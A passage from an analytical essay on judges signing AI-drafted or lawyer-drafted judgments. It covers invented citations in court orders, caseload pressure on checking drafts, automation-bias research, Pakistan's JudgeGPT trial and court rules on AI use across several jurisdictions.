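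The English Court of Appeal reached a similar result the same year, more reluctantly. In *Crinion v IG Markets*, a trading company had sued a father and son over debts on their accounts. The trial judge produced his judgment by lightly editing the electronic file of the company's closing submissions, keeping its structure and headings. The company's lawyer had written about 94% of the wording, according to Kingsley Napley's *Court of Appeal criticises first-instance judgment for “plagiarism” of Counsel’s closing submissions* (2013). The appeal judges called this "thoroughly bad practice" and agreed it gave the impression that the trial judge had not weighed both cases independently. They dismissed the appeal anyway, because they could still see from the judgment why he had decided each issue as he did.

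New Law Journal's *IG Markets Ltd v Crinion and another* (2013) summarises the ruling as allowing an English judge to rely heavily on one side's text, provided he makes clear that he has considered the other side's case and exercised his own judgment. The written judgment has to show this. That test suits text taken from a lawyer's submissions, which are openly partisan and often omit the opponent's best points. But a language model can easily add two paragraphs that treat the losing side's arguments with respect, whether or not the judge has read them.

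Challenges sometimes succeed. A comment on the Slaw article describes a 1998 Ontario case in which a judge had copied everything from the lawyers. The appeal court found no sign that he had tried to consider the case fairly or decide it independently.

In all these cases, the losing side could prove the copying because the original was in the court file. One of the *Crinion* judges, Stephen Sedley, said that technology had made copying "seductively easy" and also "embarrassingly easy to demonstrate". Copying from a draft produced by the court's own software is hard to demonstrate, because the losing side never receives the draft and has nothing to compare with the judgment.

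### Invented cases in signed orders

Language models sometimes invent court decisions, complete with names and page numbers. If a judgment cites one, anyone with a legal database can discover the error.

In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), the Court of Appeals of Georgia reviewed a divorce that Sufyan Esaam had obtained in 2022 after notifying his wife, Nimat Shahid, only through a published announcement. Shahid, who had moved to Texas, later asked the trial court to reopen the case, arguing that he had not tried hard enough to find her. The trial court refused in an order that relied on two cases that do not exist. According to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025), Judge Yolanda Parker-Smith of DeKalb County signed the order in May 2024.

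The husband's lawyer, Diana Lynch, had apparently prepared the order, and both invented cases had already appeared in one of her own filings. Shahid pointed them out on appeal. Lynch's reply did not address the point, and 11 of its 15 citations were invented or irrelevant. The appeal court cancelled the order, required a new hearing and fined Lynch the maximum of $2,500. It suspected that someone had used generative AI but made no finding on that, or on who had put the cases into the order.

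Two false citations were thus enough to get the Georgia order set aside, though 94% copied text had not been enough in England. The Georgia court normally presumes that a trial court followed the law, and it had no transcript of the hearing that might have shown otherwise. But the order cited law that did not exist, which rebutted the presumption, so the court did not have to consider whether the judge had thought about the case.

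The same problem reached the state's highest court less than a year later, in a murder case. Hannah Payne, who was serving life plus 13 years, asked for a new trial. The judge refused in September 2025, in an order that Deborah Leslie, an assistant district attorney, had largely prepared. According to the ABA Journal's *Prosecutor suspended by state supreme court for artificial intelligence use*, the justices raised the order's false citations during oral argument in March 2026. Leslie at first said that she did not believe the citations had been in the version she submitted, and that the order had been revised.

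Leslie then admitted in a sworn statement that she had used AI to draft the order and the state's briefs, and had not checked the cases it supplied. Justice Land (2026), in *Hannah Renee Payne v. The State*, wrote that at least nine citations in the order either were invented or did not support the point they were cited for. The court suspended Leslie from practising before it for six months. It cancelled the order and told the trial court to issue a new one, which neither side's lawyers may prepare. Payne remains convicted, and the new order may well refuse her a new trial again.

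In June 2026 the Court of Appeals of Georgia encountered another order of this kind, drafted by the plaintiffs' lawyer in a case involving a school district. Berman (2026), in *Trial Court's Order Contained Hallucinated Mistake*, reports that the court called the practice "regrettable". Georgia's judges had not adopted AI in any of these cases. AI-generated text reached them through the older habit of signing orders that lawyers draft, so a court that bans AI in chambers would still be exposed to it.

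### AI text from the judge's own office

In two American federal cases, the text came from the judge's staff. In July 2025 Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey withdrew an opinion in a shareholder suit against the drug company CorMedix, after a lawyer for the company pointed out false quotations and misdescribed cases. The same month Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi replaced an order that had temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public schools. The state's lawyers had noticed that the original order named people who were not parties to the case and quoted words that were not in the law.

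Both judges explained themselves in letters to Senator Chuck Grassley, which he released that October. An intern in Neals's chambers had used ChatGPT for legal research, and a law clerk in Wingate's had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help write a draft. Each judge said that the text had gone out before the usual checks in chambers. If so, the failure was in the checking, and nothing in the letters suggests that either judge had asked a chatbot how to rule. Wingate's corrected order blocked the law again, perhaps because he had made up his mind before the clerk began drafting, or perhaps because he did not want to reverse himself in public.

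In Chubut, a province in southern Argentina, Judge Carlos Richeri convicted a man of robbery and sentenced him to two and a half years in prison. His written ruling included a sentence from a chatbot introducing a re-edited section that had no citations and was "ready to copy and paste". The appeal judges noticed it, and in October 2025 they annulled the conviction and ordered a new trial before a different judge.

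Their approach was much stricter than Canada's. In *Cojocaru* the losing party had to prove that the judge had not thought for himself, and failed even though most of the judgment came from the other side. In Chubut a single leftover sentence was enough to annul the conviction. Yet that sentence is weak evidence of who decided the case. "Re-edited" implies that an earlier version of the section existed, and Richeri may have written it himself and asked the chatbot only to tidy it. He may just as easily have asked the chatbot to produce the whole argument and then shorten it. The annulment can be right in either case, because a convicted man is entitled to know whose reasons sent him to prison.

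In March 2026, news reports described a Quebec judgment that also cited invented cases. A reader cannot tell from an invented case alone whether a party's lawyer, a clerk or the judge introduced it. Any of them could have, as the Georgia and federal cases show, and the remedy depends on which of them did.

### What a visible error can prove

A false citation in a signed judgment shows that nobody successfully checked that citation. The judge may still have read the text, because an invented case can look normal to a reader who doesn't look it up. We can infer even less from it about how the judge reached the outcome. Shahid's judge held a hearing before she signed the order, so she may have decided against Shahid there and then ignored the authorities that the lawyer added afterwards.

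The opposite mistake is to trust a judgment because it contains no errors. A judge could verify every citation in a draft and never question the result it proposed. A draft with no false citations would also look the same whether she had studied it for two days or signed it unread.

Invented citations could expose only a small share of the judgments that judges sign unread. Suppose software writes 1,000 draft judgments, of which 5% cite an invented case. Judges check 800 of the drafts and sign the other 200 unread. The checked drafts contain 40 invented cases, and if checking catches nine in ten, four get through. All ten in the unread drafts get through. The public sees 14 judgments that cite invented cases, but doesn't learn that judges signed another 190 unread, because nothing in those looks wrong.

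If a better model invents a case in only 0.5% of drafts, but judges trust it more and sign 400 drafts unread, then on the same assumptions only two or three judgments would contain invented cases. The court would seem far more careful, although its judges had signed twice as many drafts unread. Counts of AI errors in judgments are therefore a poor measure of deference, and they will become a worse one as the software improves.

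The Harris County study could show more because it had the draft, the signed version and the dates on both, so it did not depend on legal mistakes. For software, the equivalent evidence would be the system's original draft, any result the judge had entered beforehand, the edits, and the time between opening the draft and signing it. Courts rarely give such records to the parties, but an appeal court can demand something similar. In Payne's case, Georgia's Supreme Court ordered the prosecution to hand over all its communications with the trial court about the proposed order.

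## Caseload and time pressure

How long a judge spends on a draft before signing it depends partly on how many other cases are waiting. Checking a draft always takes time, but it changes the judgment only when the draft is wrong. As drafts improve, each hour of checking finds fewer mistakes, so a judge with a full docket has more reason to skip the check.

### What an hour of checking finds

Suppose a judge gets 100 draft judgments and needs half an hour to check each one against the file. When she checks a draft that reaches the wrong result, she catches and corrects it nine times in ten.

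| Wrong drafts per 100 | Errors she finds in 50 hours | Hours per error found | Wrong judgments if she checks | Wrong judgments if she signs unread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 5.6 | 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 28 | 0.2 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 56 | 0.1 | 1 |

Whether the check is worth half an hour depends on what else she could do with the time. If she would give up 20 hours of other work to prevent one wrong judgment, she should check only when drafts are wrong often enough:

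break-even error rate = time per check / (share of errors caught × hours worth spending to prevent one error)

In this example the rate is 0.5 / (0.9 × 20), or about 2.8%. She will check drafts from a program that is wrong 10% of the time, but sign drafts from a program that is wrong 2% of the time without checking them. As a result, the less accurate program leaves one wrong judgment in 100, compared with two for the more accurate program.

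A heavier caseload raises the break-even rate, the error rate above which a draft is worth checking, because every hour the judge spends on one draft keeps more people waiting. If she would now give up only ten hours to prevent an error, the rate doubles to 5.6%, and she will stop checking drafts that are wrong 5% of the time.

A judge short of time can stop checking drafts without making any error of reasoning, unlike a judge affected by anchoring or automation bias. This can still serve litigants badly, because the judge does the work of checking while the losing party bears most of the harm from a mistake. She also has to guess how often the drafts are wrong, and once she stops checking, she is unlikely to notice if they get worse.

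A court can change the calculation by making checks faster. If links from each statement to its source cut the check from thirty minutes to six, the break-even rate falls to about 0.6%, and it becomes worthwhile again to check the better program's drafts. A court could also require checks on a random tenth of drafts. One judge would learn little from checking ten drafts, but a court with 100 judges would check 1,000. At the 2% rate, it would find about 18 errors, enough for the court to notice if the number later doubled.

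### Shenzhen's 744 cases

Zheng reported that judges in Shenzhen, whose courts use a language model to help draft judgments, averaged 744 cases each in 2025, 249 more than in 2024. A judge working 250 eight-hour days would have about 2.7 hours per case, down from about four in 2024. Meetings and training would reduce that time, and working evenings would increase it. Spending half an hour checking a draft would take almost a fifth of the time available per case, up from an eighth in 2024.

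The Shenzhen court says the AI system helped its judges handle the extra cases. Judges have used it in 95% of the city's civil, commercial and administrative cases, according to Newsgd. The time spent on each document reportedly fell from an hour to about five minutes, a saving of about 55 minutes, while the time available per case fell by about 81 minutes. If the system saved this time on one document per case, that would account for about two thirds of the fall. Judges would have to save the rest on other work, such as legal research and hearings, or on reading the file.

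Other changes could also have raised the average. According to the Supreme People's Court's March 2026 work report, courts across China took in 10.8% more cases in 2025 and closed 8.9% more. If Shenzhen had matched the national growth in closures with the same number of judges, its average would have risen from 495 to about 539, leaving 205 cases per judge unexplained. Fewer judges would raise the average without anybody working faster, as would a batch of near-identical claims, such as hundreds of buyers suing the same developer.

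The mix of cases was also changing, so a case in 2025 was not necessarily the same amount of work as a case in 2024. Feng (2026), in *2025年全国法院审结一审民商事案件653.6万件*, reported that new company disputes rose by 51% nationwide in 2025. These disputes don't explain Shenzhen's increase, because they were still under 3% of new civil and commercial cases and are unlikely to be quick to resolve.

It is also unclear when the system began to affect judges' work. Zheng says the court built it in 2024, while China Daily's *Judiciary embraces AI for efficiency* (2025) dates Shenzhen's AI-assisted trials to 2023. If judges were already using parts of it in 2024, comparing the two years does not fully show its effect. Shenzhen's judges already had heavy caseloads in 2024, 40% above the national average of 354 cases per judge, according to AsiaNews' *In Shenzhen, AI improves court performance by 50 per cent*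 (2026).

The system's expansion to other cities could provide better evidence on this question. By spring 2026, 23 courts in 11 provinces had adopted it, according to AsiaNews. If the Supreme People's Court chose the next courts by lottery, researchers could compare them with courts still waiting. They should count how often judges change the drafts as well as how many cases they close, because judges could close more cases by approving drafts without reading them.

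### Busy judges without AI

Caseload affects judging even when no software is involved. In 2002 the US Justice Department sped up its internal immigration appeals, and many more immigrants took their cases on to the federal appeal courts, especially the two based in New York and San Francisco. The law professor Bert Huang found in *Lightened Scrutiny* (2011) that these two courts became less likely to overturn trial judges in civil appeals unrelated to immigration, compared with appeal courts that the surge had largely missed.

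An appeal court upholding a ruling is like a judge signing a draft judgment, in that agreeing takes less work than disagreeing. But appeal courts are legally required to defer to many of a trial judge's findings, and judges have no such duty toward a draft.

Judges seem to put more work into each case when they have fewer cases. Christoph Engel and Keren Weinshall found this effect in *Manna from Heaven for Judges* (2020), which studied a reform in Israel that cut the caseload of some judges but not others. A court that saves time with drafting software can therefore expect judges to pay closer attention to each case if caseloads stay the same, and perhaps less attention if it fills the time with new cases.

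### A ten-second limit

No published experiment appears to have given judges AI advice under a time limit. The best recent evidence comes from medicine. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology staff, nearly all qualified pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The participants first worked without AI, then assessed the same images at least two weeks later with an AI program's estimates. In each round, they had a ten-second limit per image for half of the set.

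The researchers counted an estimate as automation bias when someone first judged correctly whether the percentage was above 25, a threshold that matters for genetic testing, and then switched to the program's wrong answer. This happened in 38 of 560 estimates, about 7%, and it was equally common with and without the time limit.

| Measure | No time limit | Ten seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Average error working alone, in percentage points | 13.6 | 15.3 |
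| Average error with AI, in percentage points | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Switches from a right answer to the program's wrong one | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those 19 cases, in percentage points | 19.4 | 27.8 |
| Reliance on the program, from 0 to 1 | 0.48 | 0.54 |

The time limit made participants rely somewhat more on the program, and the difference is probably not due to chance. The measure of reliance closely resembles weight on advice. Participants under time pressure also made larger errors when they followed a wrong answer, but 19 cases in each condition are too few to be sure of this difference.

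Some of the extra reliance may have been sensible, because participants working alone made larger errors when they had to hurry. If the program's typical error was 13.6 points, the same as an unhurried participant's, the formula for combining two independent estimates gives the program a weight of 0.50 without the time limit and 0.56 with it. That increase is almost the same as the one observed. But participants also moved towards the program's advice when it was worse than their own estimate, although they moved less than when it was better.

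The 7% is hard to interpret. It understates how often participants gave way when they had the chance, because it counts all 560 estimates, including those where the program was right and nobody could have made this mistake. But people who estimate the same image twice sometimes give different answers anyway, and nobody repeated the task without AI, so some of the 38 switches may have had nothing to do with the program.

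More experienced pathologists relied on the program less, whereas experience did not protect against anchoring in the German experiments. The difference may be that the pathologists had practised the exact task for years. However, only two of the 28 had less than five years' experience.

Earlier experiments on time pressure have had mixed results. Rosbach and colleagues cite one in which people relied more on automation when short of time, and another in which they relied on it less. Time pressure strengthened anchoring when people predicted students' performance with AI, but not when consumers judged prices. A countdown also simulates a judge's caseload poorly, because judges, like pathologists, usually choose how to divide a day among too many cases and can spend an hour on the one that worries them.

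### The JudgeGPT trial in Pakistan

The largest experiment with generative AI in working courts took place in Pakistan, which has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union. Working with the country's judiciary, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash built JudgeGPT, a chatbot for trial judges (*Courts of Tomorrow*, 2026). It runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 family. For each question it searches about 129,000 Pakistani judgments and statutes, adds the ten most relevant passages to the prompt, and cites them in footnotes that the judge can open.

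The researchers randomly assigned 1,559 judges, about half of the country's trial bench, to three arms:

| Judges | Access to JudgeGPT | Training |
|---|---|---|
| 1,197 | Yes | Targeted: how to use the tool in judicial work |
| 180 | Yes | Generic: technology and law |
| 182 | No | Generic: technology and law |

Both courses had six lectures. In the targeted course, judges practised using the tool for legal research, summarising and drafting, and learned to check its answers against the sources.

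Districts with a higher share of judges who had both the tool and targeted training resolved more cases. At the median share, about 20% of judges, the gain was 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3% of the average district's total. Appeals did not rise. There were about 19 for every 1,000 resolved cases, and the estimated change was a fall of less than 1%.

### What the judges asked for

JudgeGPT's logs are a rare record of what judges do with a chatbot. A language model sorted the conversations by task and by how much of the work the judge handed over. On average, a judge only wanted information, such as the time limit for an application, in about 55% of their conversations. In another 17%, the judge had already settled the substance and wanted the tool to write it up or correct the grammar.

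In about one-fifth, the judge handed over substantive work, asking the tool to choose the outcome, supply the reasoning or write the decision, with little guidance beyond the facts. One judge described a man who had sued his brother for the accounts of a business that their late father had supposedly owned. The brother said he had started the business himself and their father had owned only the land. The judge asked the tool, "what should be the fate of case?"

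Requests like that one, for a ruling on specific facts, made up about 8% of an average judge's conversations. They don't prove that judges deferred to the chatbot, since a judge may have already reached a view and wanted to test it, or may have read the answer and rejected it. The classifying model was given only the judges' prompts, not the chatbot's replies or the eventual rulings. Still, the requests count against the claim that judges use these tools only for research and polishing.

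### What targeted training changed

How much judges used the tool depended heavily on their training. Forty weeks after getting access, judges with targeted training had logged in nearly 60 times and sent more than 200 prompts on average. Those with generic training had logged in about 20 times and sent fewer than 50.

Judges with targeted training also made more requests to improve or summarise a text and asked fewer open legal questions. Edits and summaries are usually easier to check. A judge who asks for better grammar in her own order knows what the order should say and can check the result by reading it. If she asks how a limitation rule works, she may have to look up several authorities to find out whether the answer is right. Training that moves judges towards tasks that are easier to check makes them more likely to do the checking.

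Mehmood and colleagues also report more requests in which the judge had already decided and wanted the tool to carry out the decision. They do not report that delegation of substantive work fell. The total number of requests matters as well as the share that delegate such work. A judge who delegates substantive work in a fifth of 200 prompts makes 40 such requests, as many as a judge who delegates it in four-fifths of 50. Training could therefore make a typical request safer while increasing the number of decisions a judge asks the tool to make.

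The course taught judges to verify answers, but the trial did not measure whether they did. Logs of how often judges opened the footnotes would give some evidence.

### How reliable is the 6.3%?

The output figure is much weaker evidence than readers might expect from a trial with three randomised arms, because it doesn't compare them. Court statistics were available only to the end of 2024, and the two groups with generic training didn't start until February 2025. The estimate instead compares districts that had more of the first 487 judges to receive the tool, in March 2024, with districts that had fewer.

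Those numbers depended partly on chance and partly on how many judges volunteered for the programme. A district with many volunteers might have been improving anyway. The researchers found no significant differences between more and less exposed districts beforehand, which is reassuring but doesn't rule this out.

The results also cover only one year after the tool arrived, and that year was unusual. Pakistan's district courts closed about 3.3 million cases in 2023 and almost 5 million in 2024, a rise of about 50%. The analysis subtracts the average increase from every district, but the same percentage growth adds far more cases in Karachi than in a small rural district. If trained judges were more common in the districts with the largest increases, some of that growth will look like an effect of the chatbot.

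The published figures for the share of a district's judges with the tool and targeted training show an average of 1.68 and a maximum of 48, but a share can't exceed 1. This may be only a labelling mistake, but if values like 48 entered the calculation, a few districts could have produced most of the result. Still, the estimate stayed positive when the researchers left out each region in turn.

The size of the effect is hard to believe, too. The researchers calculate that it implies about 38 extra cases a month for each judge with the tool, a third more than the usual 115. From March to August 2024, before the second group joined, the average registered user had about ten conversations a month with JudgeGPT and sent about 27 prompts. A judge might reuse one good template in many cases, but judges would have to do this very often for ten conversations to yield 38 more decisions. The tool probably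 saved some time, but the trial doesn't establish how much.

### Quality and deference

The evidence on quality is also limited. Judges submitted some of their opinions from before and after the training, and a language model compared them in pairs. It rated the later opinion higher in about 59% of comparisons for judges with targeted training, and in 42% for judges without access. Two Pakistani lawyers who rated a sample gave the same answer as the model about 71% of the time, almost as often as they agreed with each other. But a stricter statistical test could not rule out that the tool had no effect on quality. Judges also chose which opinions to submit, and the comparison could be more sensitive to good prose than to wrong findings of fact.

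Appeals are a slow and indirect measure. The trial counted only appeals within the district courts, and it will take years to learn how often higher courts reverse the decisions. Appeal rates can also change for unrelated reasons. Feng reports that China's appeal rate fell by 19.5% in 2025, when few courts had Shenzhen's system. Litigants who don't know that a chatbot suggested the result also have no special reason to appeal.

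Above all, the trial did not test whether case outcomes followed the AI's answers. JudgeGPT stored the conversations, so researchers could compare its answers to requests for a ruling with the judgments in those cases. Judges would have reached some of the same rulings without the tool, so measuring its influence would also require them to enter a provisional ruling before it answers.

The trial shows where time for such safeguards might come from. Judges reported spending about 16 hours a week on legal research and writing, and those with the tool reported no significant change. At 115 cases a month, that is about 36 minutes a case. If judges with the tool did resolve a third more cases in the same hours, the time per case fell to about 27 minutes. The nine minutes saved may have been spent typing or thinking about the case.

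Mehmood and colleagues calculate that eight judges with JudgeGPT could do the work of ten without it, and that the salaries saved would far exceed the cost of running the software. They present this as a measure of capacity, not a saving any court has made. A court that kept all ten judges and the same number of cases could use those nine minutes to check drafts, but if it cut the bench to eight, the remaining judges would need that time for their extra cases.

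## Where laws and court rules place the line

Even courts that give judges time to check drafts must decide what judges may use the software for. Lawmakers and senior judges have set different limits. Some rules depend on how strongly an output influenced the decision, while others list tasks that only a person may do. China relies mostly on holding the judge responsible, and Wisconsin on printed warnings. The EU and Brazil also regulate how the tools work. A judge can follow several of these rules and still sign whatever the program proposes.

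### When a score counts as the decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) drew a line based on influence in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender turned down an applicant with a poor score, who then asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the details secret.

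The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly serious effects. The EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if somebody else "draws strongly" on it to make or end a contract, the National Law Review reports. The court rejected the argument of SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, that it made no such decision because the lender decided independently whether to grant the loan. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), the judges relied on the German court's description of the facts, in which a low score led banks to refuse loans "in almost all cases". They also feared that applicants would otherwise lose their right to an explanation of the logic behind the score.

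The CJEU's SCHUFA ruling comes close to the idea of a de facto decision, because a person's formal power to say no doesn't settle who decided. The ruling doesn't directly reach criminal sentencing, because the GDPR excludes the work of criminal courts, prosecutors and police, which a separate EU directive covers. Article 11 of that directive contains a similar rule on automated decisions, so a defence lawyer could argue that it applies to a risk score on which a judge draws strongly. The CJEU did not decide that question in SCHUFA. The GDPR does apply to courts in civil cases, but data protection authorities can't supervise judges acting in their judicial role, so a litigant would have to raise the point before another judge.

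The test would also work less well for courts than for banks. A bank may know little about an applicant beyond the score, so if it refuses almost everyone with a low score, that is good evidence that the score determined the outcome. A judge has the whole file, and her sentence may match a program's recommendation because both are the usual result. A program can also influence every sentence even if the judge never follows its recommendation exactly. If it always recommends 12 months more than she had in mind and she moves halfway towards the recommendation, she adds six months each time, but the records show that she departed from the recommendation in every case.

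In Dane County, the judge imposed cash bail in only 52% of the cases where the risk score recommended it. That is far from "almost all", so the score would probably not count as the decision. The modest effect found in the trial supports this conclusion. Cases like the Chinese plea recommendations are harder, because judges adopt more than 90% of them and nobody knows how often they would have chosen the same sentence on their own.

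### Tasks that only a judge may do

Quebec's courts avoid the problem of measuring AI's influence by discouraging its use for certain tasks. Their four chief judges signed joint guidelines on 31 August 2026, a few months after the news reports about invented cases in a Quebec judgment. In *Lignes directrices sur l’utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*, they advise judges not to use generative AI for legal reasoning, analysing facts, assessing evidence or credibility, determining the outcome, or drafting any part of the reasons.

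The guidelines are recommendations, although some of the wording is stricter. CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning* (2026) translates one passage as saying that AI "must not be used" if its effect is to determine the outcome or formulate the reasons. The article also reports that judges may use AI to correct, rephrase or translate text they have already written. The French original excludes draft judgments from this permission, so a judge should not use a chatbot to edit her ruling even if she did all the reasoning herself.

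Keeping the program out of the analysis is the surest protection against anchoring, since a judge can't be influenced by a suggested outcome she never sees. It also preserves whatever she learns from trying to write the reasons. But the guidelines allow some tasks that could influence her earlier in the case. She may ask for a "strictly descriptive" summary of a witness's testimony if she checks it against the recording or transcript. The chief judges allow a tool to help restate what somebody said, but only the judge may select what is relevant.

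A short summary can't separate those two things. Suppose a witness testifies for three hours and hesitates once about the date of a payment. If the program omits the hesitation, it has in effect treated it as irrelevant. The judge can confirm that every sentence of the summary is accurate and still miss the weak point in the testimony. To notice the omission, she would have to read the whole transcript, and the chief judges admit that checking may cancel out the time saved.

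An optional checklist at the end of the guidelines covers whether the judge formed her own analysis before consulting the tool and kept a record of it. In the Spanish experiments, people judged less accurately when they saw wrong advice before giving their own judgment. Some who judged first still deferred to the advice once they saw it, and a record would show whether a judge had done the same.

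Italy put a similar list into a statute. Article 15 of Law 132 of 2025 reserves to the judge every decision on interpreting and applying the law, on assessing facts and evidence, and on the ruling itself. The statute binds judges, whereas Quebec's guidelines only advise them, but it rules out fewer uses of AI. For example, Quebec's guidelines advise judges not to ask a program whether a witness seems credible. An Italian judge could ask, and if she then made up her own mind, she would arguably have kept the decision for herself, even if the answer influenced her.

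Other courts use broader wording. The Supreme Court of Victoria, in Australia, permits supporting uses but excludes generative AI from judicial decision-making, according to Digital Watch's *Practice Note on AI issued by Australia's Supreme Court of Victoria*. Its chief justice, Richard Niall, wants AI to be "an aid to, not a replacement of, judicial decision-making". That phrase is so broad that even a judge who signs every draft unread could describe the software as an aid.

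Rules written for judges may not cover their staff. Two American federal judges blamed an intern and a law clerk for the AI errors in their rulings. Yet in Canadian Lawyer's survey of Canadian courts, *How Canada's courts are regulating, using, and evaluating generative AI*, only three said they had rules for clerks' use of generative AI. The Court of Appeal of Newfoundland and Labrador doesn't approve of generative AI for judges or clerks, but it has no specific rules on its use.

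### Holding the judge responsible

China's courts allow AI into far more of a judge's work and rely on the judge staying responsible for the result. In its 2022 opinions on judicial AI, the Supreme People's Court said that AI may not replace the judge in any case, however advanced the technology becomes. According to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice, the same opinions encourage courts to use AI throughout a case, including to draft and review documents. Judges keep the right to decide, and any user may stop using an AI service.

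The court's president, Zhang Jun, repeated the position in his annual work report to the national legislature on 9 March 2026. According to Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026), he said that AI must keep an "assistive" role and that only judges can bear judicial responsibility. Shenzhen's guidelines on software agents, which can plan and carry out tasks by themselves, apply the same principle. SRIBD reports that they forbid courts to delegate decisions and forbid anyone to disable built-in controls such as audit trails. An audit trail could help show who decided what, if someone examines it.

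Holding the judge responsible establishes who is to blame for a wrong judgment, but not whether she formed her own view. If one judge works out a 24-month sentence from the file and another signs a recommendation of 24 months within a minute of seeing it, both remain fully responsible, and their judgments may look the same.

Holding judges responsible for their decisions does not always make them more careful, since following the program can seem safer. Chinese practice gives judges reasons both to question the program and to follow it. Disciplinary committees can examine whether a judge caused serious harm through gross negligence, but the 2022 opinions also encourage courts to use deviation alerts. Some courts make judges explain a flagged sentence to their superiors, so using their right to ignore the software may be a lot of trouble.

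The opinions are policy guidance that nobody can enforce directly. The Oxford Institute notes that they don't cover violations, so a court would have to use the general law on judges to discipline a judge for misusing AI.

### Warnings in Wisconsin

*State v. Loomis* (2016) is the best-known attempt to control the use of a risk score with a written warning. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing the police and driving a car without its owner's consent. The trial judge mentioned his high COMPAS scores when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis objected that he couldn't challenge the scores because the developer kept their calculation secret.

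Besides requiring the warning, Wisconsin's Supreme Court ruled that a score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and that the judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Loomis lost because the trial judge had given such reasons and said he would have imposed the same sentence without the scores.

The counterfactual test is whether the trial judge would have given Loomis the same sentence without seeing the scores, but the only evidence was the judge's own account. Most of the German lawyers who rolled dice before passing sentence called the roll irrelevant, yet it influenced their sentences. The trial judge may have been right about himself, but he couldn't check, because he couldn't sentence Loomis again without having seen the scores.

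Judges can also easily satisfy the requirement to give independent reasons. Facts that support six years in prison will often also support five, so a judge could add a year because of the score and then justify the total with the defendant's record. Similar warnings did not change American volunteers' bail decisions, but Wisconsin's warning may still help defence lawyers, who can quote it when arguing that the judge should disregard a score.

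### Regulating the tools

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the developers of AI systems as well as on the courts that use them. It classifies a system as high-risk if a judge uses it to research or interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to a particular case. Purely administrative tools, such as software that removes names from judgments, are not in this category. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can disregard or override an output and stay aware of what the Act calls automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

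How much this helps will depend on what developers build. If they only print a caution above each draft, European judges will get roughly what Wisconsin's judges have. Developers could instead require the judge to enter a provisional result before the draft opens, link every statement to its source, or record how long the judge spent on the text. The Act doesn't prescribe any of these, although it requires high-risk systems to keep logs.

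Article 6 of the Act also exempts certain systems that only improve the result of a completed human activity or do preparatory work. It exempts certain systems that detect deviations from earlier decisions too, provided they aren't meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. A company that sells outcome-first drafting software could argue that the judge has already decided and the software only improves the wording. That argument is weak if the reasons are part of the decision. A deviation alert that arrives before the judge signs is meant to influence her, which weakens the case for exempting it. None of these exceptions covers systems that profile individuals.

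Since 2 February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. Its duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the amendments known as the digital omnibus move the date for high-risk court tools to 2 December 2027. Until then, European courts can buy drafting software that is not subject to the Act's rules on human oversight.

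Brazil's National Council of Justice set its own rules for AI in courts in Resolution 615 of 2025, which Ferrari and colleagues compare to the AI Act. The resolution bans some uses, including predicting reoffending from personality traits, and requires safeguards for others it classifies as high-risk. Ferrari, a federal judge, belonged to the working group that helped the council regulate generative AI, so she knows the rules well but isn't a detached observer.

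The resolution treats drafting as low-risk only if the judge supervises it, settles the final version and gives the instructions, especially on the merits of the case. Software can enforce part of that rule by not drafting anything until the judge has entered a result. This makes it harder to let a machine decide, which a general statement that humans remain in charge does not do. The judge could still enter the first result that comes to mind or copy one from another chatbot.

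### Who has to be told

A defendant can't object to a program's role without knowing about it. Disclosure rules vary widely, and some apply only to lawyers.

| Rule | What the parties learn | What the court records |
|---|---|---|
| Colombia, ruling T-323 of 2024 | The judge should state that she used AI and for what | The statement appears in the judgment |
| EU AI Act, once the high-risk duties apply | That a high-risk system assisted the decision, with an explanation of its role on request | Automatic logs, kept for at least six months |
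| Brazil, Resolution 615 of 2025 | The judge may mention AI drafting but need not | Automatic entry in the court's internal system |
| China, 2022 opinions | Not specified | Systems must be open to examination by the relevant authorities |
| Quebec, 2026 guidelines | No duty to disclose | An optional checklist suggests that the judge keep a record |

Chinese litigants can face much stricter rules on disclosing AI use than Chinese judges. In 2025 the Xiamen Maritime Court suspected that a lawyer had used AI to prepare a submission about an arbitration agreement. It required disclosure of the tools, the purpose and the affected passages. If the AI could affect the outcome, the court's later guidelines reportedly also require litigants to give details of their prompts and explain how they checked the answers. The 2022 opinions do not specify whether a court must tell the parties anything about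 its own software.

The Canadian lawyer Kyla Lee objects to Quebec's silence on disclosure. In *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision Against You?*, Lee (2026) points out that the losing side cannot know how the judge produced the judgment. An invented citation is the only reliable sign of AI use, so the parties' lawyers have to check the citations.

A notice that AI assisted with a judgment wouldn't help the parties much. If a court put the same sentence on every judgment, readers would soon skip it, and it wouldn't distinguish a judge who used AI to correct her spelling from one who asked it for the result. A defendant challenging a sentence would need to see the program's recommendation, and preferably also the judge's provisional view. Judges have a serious reason to resist this, because deliberations are normally secret and a judge who expects the parties to read her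 early thoughts may stop recording them. Brazil's internal log is a compromise that keeps the judge's notes from the parties but leaves the parties dependent on the court to look for problems.

### What a losing party can do

A Colombian judge voluntarily disclosed his use of AI, which allowed a higher court to review it. In January 2023, Judge Juan Manuel Padilla of Cartagena had to decide whether an autistic child's family should pay certain medical fees. He asked ChatGPT questions and copied the questions and answers into his judgment, which favoured the child.

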